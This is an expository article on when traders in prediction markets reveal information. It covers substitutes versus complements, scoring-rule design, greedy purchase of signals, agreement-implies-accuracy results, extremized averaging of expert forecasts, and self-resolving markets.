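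This connects the market to *Bayesian persuasion*, the study of how to influence someone's decision by choosing what information to reveal. If Alice's signal is either high or low, Bob's expected profit can be plotted as a curve against the probability that an observer would give to her signal being high. Her first trade can move that probability up or down, but the average of the possible new values must equal the starting value. Bob's expected profit before she trades is the average height of the curve at those new values, and Alice wants that average to be as low as possible.

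If the curve lies above the straight line joining its ends, she should reveal everything, which sends the probability to 0 or 1. If the curve is convex, she should reveal nothing. Many curves are convex over only some of their range, and then revealing part of the signal can be best.

For example, suppose Alice's signal is equally likely to be high or low. If it is low, the event has probability 0.3, and Bob's signal is high with probability 0.3, independently of the event. If Alice's signal is high, there is a 0.6 probability that the event happens and Bob's signal is high, a 0.2 probability that neither is true, a 0.1 probability that only the event happens, and a 0.1 probability that only Bob's signal is high. Bob's signal therefore helps predict the event only when Alice's is high.

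Honesty earns Alice 0.119 and silence earns her 0.108. She can do better with the third kind of plan that Gao and colleagues identified. If her signal is low, she forecasts 0.36. If it is high, she gives her honest forecast of 0.7 about 82% of the time and says 0.36 otherwise. This earns her 0.125. Bob expects 0.192 after a forecast of 0.7 but only 0.018 after 0.36, so she gains by sometimes hiding a high signal among the low ones. (Bob's signal violates distinguishability when Alice's is low, but she doesn't need it then. A very weak link to the event would remove the violation and barely change the figures.)

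Finding the best plan is harder when signals have many possible values. Kong and Schoenebeck showed how to approximate it efficiently when Alice's signal has a fixed number of values, and Anunrojwong and colleagues gave efficient algorithms for further cases. These methods apply to two traders and three turns. There is no comparable general prediction for markets with many traders whose signals fall between substitutes and complements.

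### Whether information arrives at all

In 2012, the economist Michael Ostrovsky studied a different question, whether all the traders' information eventually reaches the price. He found that it does, in any equilibrium, if the contract is *separable*. Roughly, this means that whenever information is still missing from the price, at least one trader can profit by using what she knows. A contract on the XOR of two fair bits is not separable, because a price of 0.5 gives neither trader a profitable trade.

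Ostrovsky did not show how long this takes. Chen and colleagues prove that if trading can continue indefinitely and signals are independent, no equilibrium reveals everything within a finite number of trades. If one did, and Alice and then Bob made the last two revealing trades, Alice would do better to bluff on hers and trade again after Bob. The two results are compatible because a price can keep approaching the right value without ever reaching it. However, Chen and Waggoner note that nobody has proved that such endless markets always have an equilibrium if later profits count as much as early ones.

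### Evidence from experiments

*Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Jian and Sami, 2012) reports a laboratory test of the predictions about timing. The experiment used markets based on scoring rules. Participants' signals were either independent or conditionally independent, and the trading order was either fixed and known to everyone or left open. According to Gao and colleagues, participants behaved as the theory predicts when the order was fixed. Markets with a fixed order also produced more accurate forecasts.

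This supports the theory under the conditions it assumes. Most working markets let people trade whenever they like, so the experiment gives less reason to trust the theory's predictions there. Gao and colleagues interpret the results as suggesting that behaviour depends on whether participants think about what the others know, which may be easier when they trade in a known order.

*Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2019) reports a later experiment on whether, rather than when, information reaches the price. It studies traders who have no precise probabilities and judge each forecast by the worst case they consider possible. In one example, a contract pays 1 if Britain votes for Brexit. The first trader knows only whether the referendum will go ahead, and the second knows enough to work out the result if it does. If the price opens at 0 and the first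 trader can't rule out that Brexit has no chance, she leaves the price at 0 whether or not the vote is cancelled. The second trader therefore learns nothing from her and also leaves it there. The price can stay at 0 even when their combined information implies that Brexit will happen.

This contract is separable, so the price would reach 1 if the traders had precise probabilities. It would also reach 1 if the market opened at 1 instead of 0. In laboratory experiments, Galanis and colleagues found that markets for separable contracts could fail to combine traders' information, and that the opening price affected how much of it the forecast reflected.

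## How to use the test to design markets, buy information and combine forecasts

A market's sponsor usually can't change what traders know, but can choose how to score them. That choice can affect when traders reveal their information. For example, the two 80% readings of an event with a starting probability of 0.9 were substitutes under the logarithmic score but complements under the quadratic one.

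### Choosing a scoring rule

Chen and Waggoner advise a sponsor who wants early forecasts to make the expected-score curve G bend sharply near the starting probability and less further away. A change in belief is worth more where G bends more. The first trader starts from the initial probability, so she earns a lot for her information. Later traders start from beliefs that have already moved to where G bends less, so they earn less for a change of the same size.

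An extreme case is a V-shaped curve with its corner at the starting probability. A sponsor could create one by letting each forecaster either buy or sell one $1 contract at $0.90. One 80% reading is then worth $0.108, because it tells the forecaster which side to take. A second reading adds nothing, because she takes the same side if it agrees with the first, and otherwise her belief returns to 0.9, where neither side is profitable.

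This score isn't strictly proper, because every forecast on the same side of 0.9 earns the same amount. Adding the quadratic score makes it strictly proper. Under the quadratic score alone, the first reading is worth 0.030 and the second adds 0.038. Under the combined score, the first is worth 0.138 and the second still adds 0.038, so the readings become weak substitutes.

No score will do this for universal complements, such as the XOR of two independent bits that each equal 1 with probability 0.4. The probability that the XOR is 1 starts at 0.48. One bit moves it only to 0.4 or 0.6, but both bits together move it to 0 or 1. Flattening G can't make up for this difference, because a convex curve can't be flatter than a straight line, and even on a straight line a move twice as long is worth twice as much. Chen and Waggoner prove that two signals about a yes-or-no event are complements in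 every decision if neither alone can move the probability by more than some amount r, and both together always move it by at least 2r.

Anunrojwong shows how to search for a suitable score using a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. The unknowns are the heights of G at every belief that some group of signals could produce. The inequalities that define weak substitutes and the conditions that make G convex are all linear in those heights. One more constraint rules out a score that pays the same for every forecast. A solver then either finds suitable heights or proves that none exist.

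The program can become very large. Ten yes-or-no signals can produce up to 59,049 different beliefs, because each signal may be a yes, a no or still unseen. If the signals are interchangeable, only the numbers of yeses and noes matter, so there are at most 66 beliefs. Anunrojwong proves that a solver needs only polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of signals) when interchangeable signals are conditionally independent, or when they are independent and the event depends only on how many take each value.

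Anunrojwong also tries the method on five coins that each land heads with probability 1/3. There are 64 events that depend only on the number of heads, and the thesis lists ten for which some score makes the coins weak substitutes. The list omits the event that all five land heads, and its opposite, although the thesis proves that both work. No score works for the event that at least three land heads.

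The main practical difficulty is that the designer must know the information structure, because the program takes as input the exact beliefs that each combination of signals would produce. A sponsor rarely knows this much about what traders might have seen. Anunrojwong leaves open how to design a score with only partial knowledge. The program also tests only for weak substitutes, while early revelation is guaranteed only for strong ones, so a trader might still gain by revealing only part of her signal.

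The resulting score may also be hard to explain to traders because it is just a list of numbers. Anunrojwong suggests building G as a weighted sum of familiar curves and using the linear program to choose the weights.

### Choosing which information to buy

The same test helps a single decision-maker choose which information to collect. A company might have a budget for data sets, or a city might have five sensors to place. Chen and Waggoner define the problem as choosing the most valuable group of signals that the constraints allow.

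If the signals are weak substitutes and the limit is on how many to buy, a *greedy* method works well. The buyer repeatedly buys whichever signal adds the most value to those already bought. Suppose the limit is five. At each step, the best five signals together would add no more than the sum of what each would add alone, so at least one of them would close at least a fifth of the gap between the value of the buyer's current signals and the value of the best five. Each purchase therefore leaves at most four-fifths of the gap. After five purchases, at most 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the original gap remains, so the buyer has at least 67% of the best possible improvement.

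As the limit grows, this guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Other algorithms achieve about the same fraction when signals have different prices. No algorithm can guarantee more for weak substitutes unless it evaluates exponentially many groups of signals.

When signals are complements, choosing which ones to buy can be intractable. Suppose a buyer may choose 20 of 40 signals, and every group of 20 or fewer is worthless except for one unknown group of 20. Evaluating smaller groups doesn't help find it, and there are about 138 billion groups of 20. Chen and Waggoner prove that no algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the best value for complements without exponentially many evaluations. This is true even if the signals are independent fair coin flips, because any assignment of values to groups of flips can come from some decision problem, as long as adding a flip never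 lowers a group's value.

The buyer also needs a way to evaluate a group of signals. Chen and Waggoner's method draws random cases from the information structure, works out the belief the signals would produce in each case, and averages the payoffs from the best decisions given those beliefs. If the payoffs lie within a one-point range, about 18,400 draws give an estimate within 0.01 of the true value, with 95% confidence. Because the method draws cases from the information structure, the buyer, like the market designer, needs a good model of the information before paying for it.

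When the buyer can look at each signal before choosing the next, the greedy method keeps its guarantee if the signals are *pointwise* weak substitutes, meaning that no particular observation raises the value of another signal. Ordinary weak substitutes aren't enough for the proof, because observing one signal lowers the value of the others only on average. A surprising observation could make a later signal unusually valuable, and a plan that allowed for this might do better than the greedy method.

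The pointwise condition is hard to meet. Under the logarithmic score, three readings that are each 80% accurate fail it even if the event's initial probability is 50%, because when the first two disagree, the third is worth more than the second was.

Chen and Waggoner present these results as a common explanation for earlier work, not as new algorithms. Researchers had already used diminishing returns to place sensors and to choose observations one at a time.

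### Forums and contests

In 2009, Shaili Jain, Chen and David Parkes studied when people post answers on question-and-answer forums. In one version of their model, as Chen and Waggoner describe it, each person can post once, and the asker secretly draws a threshold between the value of having no information and the value of having all of it. The person whose answer raises the value of the information posted so far past the threshold wins.

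A person's chance of winning is therefore proportional to what her answer adds. Suppose two people each hold one of the 80% readings, and the event starts with a probability of 0.9. The first to answer wins 55% of the time if the asker's payoffs follow the logarithmic score, but the second wins 56% of the time if they follow the quadratic score. It is best to answer as early as possible with substitutes, whatever the others do, and to wait with complements.

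In 2009, Jain and colleagues assumed values for groups of answers without saying where those values came from. Chen and Waggoner derive the values from the asker's decision, but they don't analyse the other ways of picking a winner that Jain and colleagues considered.

Chen and Waggoner also apply their reasoning to a type of machine-learning contest that Jacob Abernethy and Rafael Frongillo proposed in 2011. Contestants take turns revising a shared model, and each earns the amount by which her revision reduces the model's error on test data. The expected payments match those of a prediction market with a suitable scoring rule, so contestants should contribute early if their information is substitutes and wait if it is complements.

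Different beliefs about the data may lead to the same best model, and then the score isn't strictly proper. Contestants may also be unable to infer what someone else knows from her revision. Chen and Waggoner think both problems can be overcome but only sketch the argument. They also don't establish when data sets are substitutes, which an organiser would need to know.

### When agreement implies accuracy

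When a market price settles, traders may have pooled their information. In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2023) study when agreement means that information has been pooled, in the case of two honest people who exchange messages about an unknown quantity between 0 and 1. The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that such people can reach agreement by taking turns stating their forecasts. In 2005, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that the number of messages they need doesn't depend on how much they know.

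But they may agree on a poor forecast, as Alice and Bob do when each sees one of two fair bits and they have to forecast the XOR. Frongillo and colleagues rule this out with a condition called *rectangle substitutes*. Imagine a grid with a row for each signal Alice might have and a column for each signal Bob might have. Her messages narrow the rows to a set S, and his narrow the columns to a set T, so what they have said always picks out a rectangle. Signals are rectangle substitutes if they pass the weak test inside every rectangle that has positive probability. If m(X, Y) is the forecast of someone who knows X about Alice's signal and Y about Bob's, the condition for squared error is

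E[(m(a, b) − m(S, b))²] ≤ E[(m(a, T) − m(S, T))²],

where a and b are the exact signals and the averages are over the rectangle. Learning Alice's exact signal must move the forecast of someone who knows Bob's exact signal no further, on average, than the forecast of someone who knows only S and T.

By the main theorem, if a quarter of the mean squared gap between two people's forecasts is at most ε, each forecast has a mean squared error of at most 10ε^(1/3). The error is measured against the forecast they would make if they shared everything they know. This holds for any conversation that leads to agreement.

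The proof divides the possible forecasts into narrow bands. If Alice and Bob nearly agree, Bob can usually guess which band Alice's forecast is in, so learning the band would barely change his own forecast. Learning the rest of her signal after that wouldn't change it much either. Her exact signal would move the forecast of someone who knew only the band by less than the band's width, and by rectangle substitutes it would move Bob's forecast no further on average.

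The bound is loose. It guarantees a typical error of at most 0.1 only if the two forecasts are typically within about 0.00006 of each other. A planned exchange gives a much stronger guarantee. If Alice and Bob each state their initial forecast, rounded to the nearest 0.01, and then update, their typical error is at most 0.01.

Rectangle substitutes and Chen and Waggoner's strong substitutes strengthen the weak test in different ways. Under the strong condition, one person's signal may be partly known, possibly with noise, and the test averages over everything that might have been revealed. Under the rectangle condition, both signals may be partly known, but without noise, and the test must hold in each rectangle. For two-valued signals, the rectangle condition is the same as the weak condition.

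If signals fall slightly short of the rectangle condition, the guarantee weakens by the size of the shortfall. The theorem also extends to other measures of error, including relative entropy. For that measure, conditionally independent signals always satisfy the condition, because they remain conditionally independent inside every rectangle. Kong and Schoenebeck had already proved in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* that, for such signals, if a market with the logarithmic score converges, its price reflects all the traders' information.

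All of this assumes that people report honestly. Strong substitutes give traders a reason to reveal what they know, while rectangle substitutes ensure that honest people who agree are close to the right answer. Frongillo and colleagues leave open which conditions would do both when traders can reveal only part of their information at a time.

### Combining experts' forecasts

Someone combining several experts' forecasts often doesn't know what evidence is behind them or how much of it overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for methods that work reasonably well whatever the evidence and however much it overlaps. They measure how much the combined forecast reduces squared error relative to the starting forecast, as a share of the largest reduction that someone who knew every signal could achieve.

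No method can guarantee any improvement if the signals are unrestricted, because the answer might be the XOR of the experts' signals. If the signals are weak substitutes, following one of k experts at random guarantees 1/k of the possible improvement, and no method can guarantee more.

Neyman and Roughgarden prove this limit with an example based on secret sharing, a way of splitting a secret among several people. The secret is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a random number r between 1 and k is announced. Any r experts can work out the secret by pooling what they know, but a smaller group learns nothing about it. Averaged over r, each extra expert adds the same amount of information, so the signals just pass the weak test. But unless r is 1, every expert forecasts 0, so combining the forecasts reveals nothing about the secret.

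*Projective substitutes* exclude this case. The condition requires that when one group of experts predicts another group's forecast, telling both groups an extra expert's signal never makes the prediction worse on average. The secret-sharing example violates this. When r is 2, any expert can predict that any other will forecast 0. But if one expert learns another's share, she knows the secret, and the other can no longer predict her forecast.

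Under this condition, averaging the forecasts guarantees more than picking an expert at random. Someone who also knows the starting forecast can do better still by *extremizing*, which means moving the average further away from the starting forecast. The guaranteed shares are:

| Experts | Random expert | Average | Extremized average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.520 | 0.596 |
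| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.412 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.314 |

Extremizing helps because each expert stays close to the starting forecast to allow for what she doesn't know. Averaging keeps that caution even when the experts know different things. With many experts, the recommended factor approaches √3, or about 1.73. If economic growth is usually 3% and a large panel's average forecast is 2%, multiplying the one-point gap by 1.73 gives an adjusted forecast of about 1.3%.

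These are worst-case guarantees, so they weaken as the number of experts grows, even though adding experts often helps in practice. Someone who knew how the experts' evidence overlapped could choose a better adjustment.

### Markets whose outcome nobody checks

Some questions never get a clear answer, such as what would have happened under a different policy. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that uses its own final forecast in place of the outcome. Traders report once each, in sequence, and the market closes with a fixed probability after each report. The last few traders receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives the expected value of the usual logarithmic payment, calculated using the final forecast as the probability of the event. If a trader moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 and the final forecast is 0.7,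 she earns 0.7 × 0.678 − 0.3 × 1.322 = 0.078 bits.

Paying people to match someone else's forecast can encourage two kinds of dishonesty. One is exaggeration, which may tempt Alice if the final trader sees and trusts her report. Suppose the final trader has no information of her own and repeats Alice's report. Moving the forecast from 0.5 to an honest 0.8 earns Alice 0.278 bits, but claiming 0.99 earns her 0.919 bits, provided that 0.99 is a forecast she might honestly have made.

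If the final trader doesn't see Alice's report, Alice may hedge instead. Suppose each trader has a signal that is right 80% of the time about an event that starts at 50%. If Alice's signal favors the event, she believes its probability is 0.8, but she reports 0.608 because she expects the final trader's forecast to average that.

In the proposed market, the final trader's forecast draws on every report and on signals that arrived after Alice's. With enough later signals, Alice's report has little influence on the final forecast, and she expects that forecast to be close to her own honest one. The number needed depends on how informative the signals are. For 80% readings and an even starting probability, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula gives nine, so the last nine traders would receive the flat fee.

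The proof assumes conditionally independent signals, which are strong substitutes under the logarithmic score. It also assumes that different signals lead to different forecasts and that every signal is at least somewhat informative. Each report then reflects everything known so far, so each trader needs only one turn. Without conditional independence, reports may leave information out, as they do when the outcome is the XOR of the traders' signals, and later signals may not outweigh an early lie.

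Honesty is an equilibrium of this market but not the only one. Traders could also all leave the starting forecast unchanged, but they would then earn nothing from the scoring rule.

The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) considers "market" a misnomer for this design, because the design is closer to scoring a sequence of people against one another's reports. The review also discusses a conventional market from 2019 on whether scientific findings would replicate. Its organisers settled it using the final prices because the replications were taking too long, and it predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. But the traders had expected an ordinary market, so its success is weak evidence of how people behave when they know that nobody will check the outcome.
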